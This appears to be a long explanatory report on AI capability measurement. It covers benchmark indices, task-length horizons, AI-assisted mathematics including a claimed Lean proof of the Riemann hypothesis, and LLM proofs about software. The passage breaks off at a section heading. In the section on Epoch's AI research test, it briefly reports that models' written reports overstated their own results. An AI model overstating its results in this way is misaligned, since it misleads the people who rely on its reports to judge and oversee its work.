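Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, analysed dozens of open models' scores on standard benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation.

The research group Epoch AI uses this pattern to merge many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average of scores would be misleading, because few models have taken every benchmark and 60 per cent on one may be more impressive than 90 per cent on another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark gets one for its difficulty, D, and another, s, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then searches for the numbers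 that best reproduce all the known scores with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models have been tested on both of theirs. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In November 2026 it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

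The formula shows why gains on easy and hard tasks can come at different times. In this invented example, s is 0.1, the easier benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and the harder one has a difficulty of 190:

| Model's ability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 50% | 2% |
| 170 | 88% | 12% |
| 190 | 98% | 50% |

Ability rises by 20 points from each row to the next. Someone who follows only the easier benchmark will see rapid progress and then a plateau, while someone who follows only the harder one will see almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Between the first two rows, the easier score rises 38 points and the harder one less than 2, which a sceptic could easily mistake for proof that progress doesn't carry over to harder tasks.

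The common factor is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. Children's reading and arithmetic both improve with age, but reading lessons don't teach long division. Newer models likewise tend to have more computing power, more data and better training, so their scores rise together even if one skill does nothing for another. This is a good reason to expect the next model to be better at most things, but a much weaker reason to expect that training on school mathematics will make a model good at legal work.

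A single number also hides differences between models of similar overall ability. Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second pattern in the scores, in which some models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because these were mostly Anthropic's models.

And the index covers only work that someone has turned into a benchmark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. A single test doesn't show whether models are getting closer to that standard, but it does show that a model can have a top score on the index and still fail at an ordinary research job.

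### Can easy problems teach a model to solve hard ones?

Labs would like models trained on easy problems to solve hard ones, because nobody has answers to the hardest problems to train on. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They gave open models a little extra training or a few worked examples, using either easy or hard questions, and then tested the models on hard questions. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including the school grade a question was meant for. The models that had seen easy questions often did about as well as those that had seen hard ones.

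These models had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, including a lot of university science. A few easy questions probably taught them how to use what they had learned, so the experiment is weak evidence that easy questions can supply knowledge a model lacks.

A later study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. It ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of models had done on them, rather than by human opinions of difficulty. Improvement at one level often failed to carry over to another, and neither easy nor hard training data produced consistent gains across the whole range.

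The two studies' results may differ partly because their definitions of "hard" differ. A university chemistry question is hard for most people, but it may be easy for a model trained on the textbook. The gap is larger when "hard" questions are defined as those that models get wrong.

Both experiments used small amounts of extra training on a finished model. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, works differently. It reinforces successful attempts, so a model can learn from a problem it solves once in 200 attempts but not from one it never solves. Training on problems near the edge of a model's ability can enable it to solve slightly harder ones occasionally, and the next round of training can use those. The process needs problems at every level of difficulty, because a large gap could stop it. It also needs the quick, reliable marking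 that Narayanan found missing in law.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* what looked like a hard limit for models that write out their reasoning before answering. They tested these and ordinary models on four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not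 help much.

Alex Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which began as a joke and listed the model Claude Opus as an author, but made some good points. The models had to print every move, and the number of moves roughly doubles with each disc, so large puzzles ran into limits on the length of an answer. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models did well on a 15-disc tower. In another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve larger versions that had no solution.

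*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published the following month by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, tested both sides' claims. Given only solvable river crossings, models handled more than 100 pairs, so their earlier collapse on that puzzle came from a mistake in the test. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was partly real, since models still ran into trouble at around eight discs even when they could give the moves in shorter stages.

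Even a real collapse doesn't require reasoning to break down at some special size. A tower of n discs needs at least 2^n − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, its chance of finishing is:

| Discs | Moves | Right on 99.9% of moves | Right on 99.99% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
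| 15 | 32,767 | Almost 0% | 4% |

The third column drops steeply when plotted against the number of discs, even though the model is equally good at every move. Making the model ten times as accurate shifts the drop by only three or four discs, which a reader of the graph might dismiss as a minor gain.

Later that year Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a model for one move at a time and took repeated votes until one answer was clearly ahead. They also supplied the method for choosing the next move, so the result doesn't show that a model could have found that method. It does show that they could keep errors from accumulating, and so get past an apparent limit, without improving the model.

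### When the work is messier

Each of METR's tasks has clear instructions, and a program scores the result. Real work often depends on earlier conversations or on knowing a large existing codebase well. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. It also warns that agents do worse on messier tasks and when a person judges the whole result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring the training of a model. They failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, the software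 that runs a finished model for its users, even though programming is supposed to be what these models do best.

A 46 per cent success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50 per cent horizon of about three hours or slightly less. The 50 per cent horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week, more than ten times as long. The gap seems to be even wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 per cent success, METR's estimated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's hours are a poor guide to how long an agent can be trusted with a real research task.

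A rough calculation suggests that models are improving on both tidy and real tasks, but more slowly on real ones, so the gap between the two horizons does not imply a plateau. If a typical task in OpenAI's range takes three hours, Ord's constant-rate formula implies that the rise from 23 to 46 per cent nearly doubled the horizon, from 1.4 hours to 2.7. With k at 0.6, the horizon nearly tripled. Over the same seven months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have nearly quadrupled. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

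Even this comparison is unreliable, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks, which lowers the success rate, but researchers also learn which tasks suit an agent, which raises it.

The gap is clearer on tasks that no program can grade. In one of METR's new tests, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, partly for the same reason the tasks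 are hard to train on.

Being able to measure success is not always enough either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could run experiments and measure how well each idea worked, and they spent thousands of dollars doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' written reports overstated these results. Compounding error explains little on this kind of task, since more careful work on the wrong idea would not have closed the gap. This is only one task, however, and it no longer works as a test of invention, because the two newer models that did better knew about the human method from their training.

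### Failing at easy tasks

A model good enough for hard tasks has not always mastered the easy ones, though all of this assumes it has. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

A starting question was included only if at least one of five recent models answered it incorrectly at least once in four attempts, and reviewers agreed that it was simple, familiar and embarrassing to get wrong. The researchers then grouped the questions into families of four close variants, so that a lucky answer to one would not count as mastery.

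The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variants. Across all 18, the gap between answering correctly at least once and answering correctly consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Accumulating errors can easily cause a drop like the one among the best models, since four independent answers that are each 97 per cent likely to be right will all be right only 89 per cent of the time.

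Questions about pictures accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text, presumably because more reasoning rarely helps a model that has misread the picture. A model can keep making errors of this kind even as its mathematics improves enormously.

These scores don't show how often models make silly mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for questions that models get wrong. Dostert did the opposite when he chose Russian sentences that his system could translate. The exam does show that a model's success on a hard task doesn't guarantee success on an easy one, so anyone who relies on a long chain of easy steps has to test those steps as well.

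### Has progress stopped, or has the test run out?

Test scores can level off because the model has stopped improving or because the test can no longer detect improvement. Scores can also keep rising after progress on the hard tasks has stopped.

| What the scores do | What may be happening | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| They level off near 100% | Few unsolved tasks remain, and some of those may have faulty answers | Check the failed tasks by hand and give the same models harder ones |
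| They stay near zero for several models | Ability is rising but is still well below the level the tasks need | Measure how far each attempt gets, or how often single steps fail |
| They collapse beyond a certain size | A constant error rate is catching up with longer tasks | Count errors per step, and confirm that the large tasks have solutions |
| The average keeps rising | Models finish the easier tasks more often while the same hard ones defeat them all | Follow each hard task separately from model to model |
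| The hardest tasks begin to fall | Models have learned the published answers, or each attempt now gets a much bigger budget | Use new tasks and hold the budget fixed |

METR's results from early 2026 belong near the first row. The confidence intervals grew because models were finishing most of the tasks, and the trend continued when METR added harder ones. The fourth row is harder to rule out. A model that finishes half of a varied set of tasks can be finishing every task of one kind and none of another, as GPT-5's consistent successes and failures suggest. If its score rose from 50 to 65 per cent, it might have become reliable on the third of tasks where its results had been mixed, without solving any of the tasks it had always failed.

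## What happened in mathematics, where the same doubt was raised?

In the winter of 2025–26, mathematicians argued about LLMs much as programmers now argue about verification. Models had begun to solve open problems, and experts suspected, with good reason at the time, that these were easy problems nobody had tried hard to solve. But by November 2026, a mathematician working with an LLM had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

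### Lost solutions and neglected problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and often offered cash for solutions. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started collecting them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the list became an informal benchmark because the problems vary enormously in difficulty and most belong to areas where LLMs do relatively well, such as number theory.

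At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open, but "open" only meant that nobody had told Bloom of a solution. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report finding published solutions to ten of the open problems and partial progress on ten others. This literature search was useful, but it didn't show that a model could prove anything new.

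Some early claims of new proofs involved problems that had already been solved. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, working with his friend Liam Price, announced that an LLM had solved Problem 333 by itself. A few hours later, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that Problem 397 was a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Barreto and Price's solution to Problem 728, on 4 January 2026, did hold up.

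Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, called the solution to Problem 728 a milestone and a sign of a real increase in capability, though people had already proved similar results by similar methods. That January, The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* also reported his reasons for caution. Many of the easier problems had never received serious study, so one could have stayed open for fifty years without anyone trying hard to solve it. He put the models' true success rate at only one or two per cent.

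Others agreed. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* (early 2026) that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as "a mid-tier or low-tier" Olympiad question. Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (13 April 2026) that the models were very good at searching long lists for "low-hanging fruit", with "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

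### From neglected problems to famous ones

That spring Price got an LLM to solve Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. People had worked on it for 60 years, according to Physics World. They had all started from Erdős's framing in terms of probability, but the model used a different approach and produced a proof less than a page long.

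On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only very slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians believed him, but the model used ideas from a distant branch of number theory to find arrangements with more pairs than he had predicted. Tim Gowers of Cambridge wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a top journal "without any hesitation". Within weeks people had improved on the result, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, had used related methods to disprove a version of another old conjecture.

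In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. He found a three-dimensional map of that kind that can't be reversed. Liu notes that experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. A counterexample is also unusually easy to confirm, because anyone can do the calculation. Checking this one in the proof assistant Isabelle took less than a day.

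On 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. All ten solutions came with Lean proofs and cost under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no figure for problems on which it had spent money without getting a result.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

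OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was far larger. It contained 722 papers, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who specialises in Lean. OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups, one for each problem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives 377 results, which must be a slightly different count of the same groups.

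*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the results are counterexamples. Most are general proofs, which are usually harder to check.

By Buzzard's count, about 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues count only complete Lean proofs and get 42 per cent of the results. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to settle an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always proved the main theorem, and Buzzard thinks it published before some of the formal proofs were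 finished.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level.

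Three of the 722 papers had been withdrawn, but hardly anyone had read them by then, so that count can't be used as an error rate. Liu's colleagues ran OSVerify, an agent that looks for mistakes in written proofs, on 11 of OpenAI's preprints, and it found mistakes in every one. Many of those mistakes may be easy to fix, but a reader can't assume that a paper is right because nobody has withdrawn it.

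### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and it equals zero at infinitely many of them. Apart from some zeros that mathematicians already understood, all of these have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that the real part is always 1/2. The closer the real parts are to 1/2, the more predictable the number of primes below any given size.

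On 11 August 2026, Anthropic announced a proof that more than two-thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. The next day, Howlett wrote in the Scientific American article *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude "couldn't pull that off", referring to a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10^16 to very roughly 10^14. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^8. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called this "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the hypothesis.

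On 20 November, a hundred days after Howlett's article, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments in the code. Alpöge had also tried to produce an English version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it.

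The argument adapts a method that mathematicians had already used to prove a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. That method depends on polynomials with zeros repeated many times at the same point, and these repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea for imitating them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against the suspicion about easy problems, because people had chosen this problem long before any LLM could attempt it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says it was reasonable to ask whether earlier results came from famous problems that happened to suit AI. But the Riemann hypothesis, he says, was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. A week before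 the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Checking the proof didn't require reading all 17 million lines, which nobody could have done. Eight days before the release, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by an AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four for Alpöge's proof and expresses "full confidence" in it.

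A formal statement may not mean what it should. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's last theorem: a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Alpöge used a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that experts had already vetted.

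Finding out whether the code compiles can be surprisingly hard. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's last theorem, and his computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and all got the same exported proof.

A formal proof can be valid without proving the intended statement, because a redefined term somewhere in an enormous library could make a theorem with an impressive name trivial. To check for this, the communities wrote a short file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. They used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and both found an exact match.

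Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check each step of a proof, and a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. The Lean project had disclosed one such bug that summer. Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted Alpöge's proof, and two of them come with mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra assumption to make the proof work.

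A Lean proof may not match the written proof published with it, a problem that none of these questions covers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper showing such a mismatch in an earlier OpenAI result about fluids. A valid Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the written argument may still be wrong. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof.

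### How much did the AI do alone?

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said it had produced most of its October results by giving a single prompt to a single agent. The proof about the 7/8 line was an exception. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

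Alpöge, by contrast, spent six weeks guiding Claude through repeated attempts, from 6 October to 16 November according to his note. Quanta Magazine says that his expertise played a major part. He is a professional number theorist who had been fascinated by the problem all his life, so the proof shows what an LLM can do with a very good mathematician, and Claude might not have managed it for someone else.

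For anyone forecasting automation, the Riemann proof is very strong evidence of capability. The October results show how much a model can do without help, though people still chose the problems and OpenAI decided what to publish. Those results matter more to a company that wants to verify software without hiring specialists, even though each is less impressive than the Riemann proof.

Better software around a model can replace some of the expert's guidance. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a result in geometry, even with an expert guiding it. Pharos, a system that organises many agents like a research group, used the same model to find a new proof in 20 hours without help. Liu works with the team that built Pharos and chose the example, so it shows only that this can happen.

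### How many attempts failed?

Tao complained in April about unreported failures. Some groups had already reported how many problems they tried, and more have done so since:

| Trial in 2026 | Where the problems came from | Tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | Bloom's list | 700 | 4 or 5 |
| First Proof, February | Eleven mathematicians' current research | 10 | About 5 by OpenAI, 6 by DeepMind |
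| Google DeepMind, May | Bloom's list, if already in formal logic | 353 | 9 |
| Bolzano, October | Open questions in research papers | 3,800 attempts | A few hundred |
| OpenAI, October | Open problems in most areas of mathematics | About 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 fully |

The first row excludes eight or nine old solutions that DeepMind's model found in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five new solutions and eight old ones, while Quanta Magazine counts four new and nine old. Counting new and old solutions together would give a success rate of nearly 2 per cent, but the model found most of these solutions in the literature.

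The table gives under 1 per cent for January and 9 per cent for October, but the problems were different each time, so the figures are not directly comparable. The models did best on the ten First Proof questions, which mathematicians had picked from their own work. These were lemmas, the intermediate steps of larger proofs, and the mathematicians already knew that they could be proved. *Bolzano* (2026), which describes an automated system for finding and attacking open questions, counts attempts instead of problems, and people still have to assess the results.

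Even in October, the model failed to produce a publishable result on about nine out of ten problems, though mathematicians couldn't solve them either. Trying OpenAI's next few models on the roughly 3,600 problems where it failed would be a good test for a plateau.

### Which doubts are left?

The objection that LLMs could only find old solutions was fair in autumn 2025, but Problem 728 showed in January that it no longer held. The objection that they could only solve problems nobody had worked on lasted until the spring. Tao and Litt were right about the models they had seen, but their statements soon became outdated because the models improved so quickly.

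Human understanding of AI proofs remains a problem. When Maier wrote on 23 November, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify it enormously. Nine mathematicians have already done this for a smaller result, publishing a clearer version of the unit distance proof alongside the original. But AI can easily produce proofs faster than people can digest them. After the solution to Problem 1196, Tao counted nearly twenty claimed solutions to Erdős problems awaiting assessment, up from one or two at a time.

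People also still choose most of the problems. Erdős posed the ones on Bloom's list, and Bloom worked out what the vague ones should mean. Even Bolzano takes its questions from papers that people wrote. None of these results shows whether an LLM can pose a question that mathematicians will still care about in fifty years. Tao wrote on 9 September that good open problems were being "mined in a non-renewable fashion", and that researchers might stop sharing promising ideas because a rumour is enough to set off a rush of AI attempts (quoted in Willison, 2026).

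### What carries over to software

Mathematicians had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis that everyone accepted, and a program that could check a proof of it. Software verification has the same kind of checker, but usually someone must first write the statement to be proved.

Some parts of mathematics have this difficulty too. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions missing from Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is Axiom's proof, presumably because a mistake in the list of building blocks would probably have made the theorem false. A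 proof doesn't offer the same reassurance for software, because leaving out a requirement makes the proof easier.

The Riemann proof weakens the argument that verification will plateau because the proofs are too long. Alpöge's proof has about 80 times as many lines and theorems as the 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel. The comparison is crude, because the two proofs are written in different languages and AI-written proofs tend to be wordy. But all 819,000 theorems and lemmas had to pass the checker, so an LLM working with an expert can complete a formal proof far larger than any kernel has needed.

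The success rates transfer less well. OpenAI could publish solutions to 372 problems and set the others aside, but a team verifying a kernel must prove every theorem. Those theorems are much easier than famous open problems, so the team should expect a far better rate than 9 per cent, though only trials on real software can show how much better.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with automatically generated inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, a dangerous error in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the compiled program needs to run, which the proof did not cover.

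## How far have LLMs got in writing proofs about software?

Computer scientists expected program proofs to become routine long before LLMs existed. In 1969 Tony Hoare published rules of reasoning that many program proofs still build on, and argued that errors would become so expensive that proving programs correct would eventually pay. By 1996 he admitted that he had badly misjudged how programmers would respond. Programs had grown far beyond the size that formal methods could comfortably handle, and hardly anyone proved anything about them, yet they worked much better than he had feared. In a paper that year, "How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?", he answered that programmers did what other engineers do. They reviewed designs, tested a lot, fixed faults in products already in use, and built in more safeguards than they strictly needed.

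Hoare tried again in 2003, when he proposed the verifying compiler as a grand challenge for computer science. An ordinary compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, and rejects programs that break the rules of the language. A verifying compiler would also check that the program was correct. Dafny's checker does roughly this for small programs, as long as somebody supplies the reasoning it can't derive automatically.

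### Small programs

The missing reasoning is often a loop invariant, a fact that holds every time the program goes round a loop. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. When the loop ends, the program has read every item, so the total must be the sum of the whole list.

In 2024 Loughridge and colleagues collected 782 programs for a benchmark called DafnyBench, deleted hints like this one and asked models to put them back. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68 per cent. In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues reported that models had reached 96 per cent on Dafny verification. They also set models a harder task, which they called vericoding, of writing both a program and its proof from only a specification. Models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a checker for the programming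 language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean.

Part of that gap comes from the tools. Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to a solver, a program that settles many logical questions automatically, while in Lean a model has to write out much more of the argument. The three languages also had different mixes of problems, so the 27 and 82 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

There was good reason to doubt that success on such small programs mattered. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) compared three earlier collections of Verus problems with real systems. Specifications averaged between 8 and 25 lines in the earlier collections and 498 lines in the real systems. Loop invariants made up 64 per cent of the proof text in one early collection, but less than 2 per cent in the real systems, which contain few loops. A model that got better at loop invariants was therefore improving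 at a skill that the harder problems rarely require. The agent AutoVerus had solved over 70 per cent of that early collection with an older model, but solved only 20 per cent of the problems from real systems with the newer o4-mini.

### Operating systems and storage

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark from eight systems that experts had already verified in Verus. They include an operating system, a memory allocator, and a controller for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across large groups of machines. In each of the 849 tasks, the model gets a single function or lemma, its specification and every definition it depends on, but none of the experts' proof. The model may assume that all the other functions meet their specifications, so it proves one piece of a system at a time.

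Every model in this table worked inside an ordinary coding agent and could run Verus as often as it liked:

| Model | Released | Tasks proved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 17% | $0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64% | $6.70 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% | $13.70 |

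The rise from 17 to 94 per cent overstates the progress made in seven months, because o4-mini is a small, cheap model and Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's flagship. The two Sonnet models, released four months apart at the same price per token, make a fairer comparison. The newer one proved 81 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the older one, and cost slightly less to run on each task.

The models needed the checker's feedback. Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct proof on the first attempt for only 3 per cent of tasks. Its proofs were also longer than necessary. Its successful proofs typically added 24 lines, compared with 9 for the experts', because it failed to predict which steps the solver would fill in unaided. In one proof, 16 consecutive lines were unnecessary.

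Yang and colleagues have good evidence that the models did not memorise the experts' published proofs. The operating system, Atmosphere, was not yet public when they ran their tests, and Opus 4.5 completed 93 per cent of its 157 proof tasks. The lines that Sonnet 4.5 added had a median overlap of 6.5 per cent with the experts' lines. LLMs also completed 33 proofs that an operating system project's own experts had not finished.

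The researchers also built a specialised agent with more than 16 helpers for particular kinds of proof step. It raised the scores of o4-mini from 17 to 41 per cent and GPT-5 from 50 to 56, but lowered those of Sonnet 4 from 64 to 58 and Sonnet 4.5 from 81 to 67. The agent's limit of 20 steps or 20 minutes per task may explain some of the drop, but the stronger models still seem to have done better when they could explore the code and plan the proof themselves.

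### Taking away the lemmas

In 460 of the tasks, the experts had split the proof into helper lemmas, and the model received the statements of those lemmas without their proofs. That is a lot of help, since choosing the intermediate facts is often the hardest part of a proof. Without the lemmas, Sonnet 4.5's score on these tasks fell from 71 to 57 per cent. Opus 4.5's score fell only from 92 to 87 per cent, so it could usually break up a proof on its own.

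Results were much worse on the Kubernetes controller, where specifications average 2,037 lines and the experts' proofs depend on long chains of lemmas. Without those lemmas, Opus 4.5 proved 41 per cent of 58 tasks and Sonnet 4.5 proved 19 per cent.

A common obstacle in this project is the inductive invariant, a fact that must still hold after the next step if it holds now. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 each time, and someone wants to prove that it never equals 7. "The counter is not 7" is true at the start, but it could be true now and false after the next step, since a counter at 5 would go to 7. The solution is to prove the stronger fact that the counter is always even. Adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, and 7 is odd. Proving more to make a proof easier seems counterintuitive, and novices find it hard as well. For the controller, the prover has to think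 of facts about every possible state of a whole system. Facts of this kind also took most of the effort in the larger stage of the seL4 proof.

Harder proofs cost much more. Dividing the average cost of a task by the success rate gives the price of a finished proof, with failures included:

| Tasks given to Opus 4.5 | Proved | Average cost per task | Cost per finished proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 849, with lemmas supplied | 94% | $13.65 | About $15 |
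| The 460 with their lemmas removed | 87% | $52 | About $60 |
| The Kubernetes controller, lemmas removed | 41% | $96 | About $230 |

One controller task cost more than $500 before the model stopped without finishing it. Yang and colleagues doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars to verify a function, and pay again each time they edit it.

That is expensive compared with a test, but not compared with an expert. The 20 person-years behind seL4's 10,000 theorems work out at about three and a half hours per theorem, or $350 if an expert's time costs $100 an hour. However, this comparison favours the model, because the experts proved all 10,000 theorems and their time included working out what to prove. On the controller, a person would still have to handle the 59 per cent of tasks that Opus 4.5 failed.

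### Why one model scored both 94 and 31 per cent

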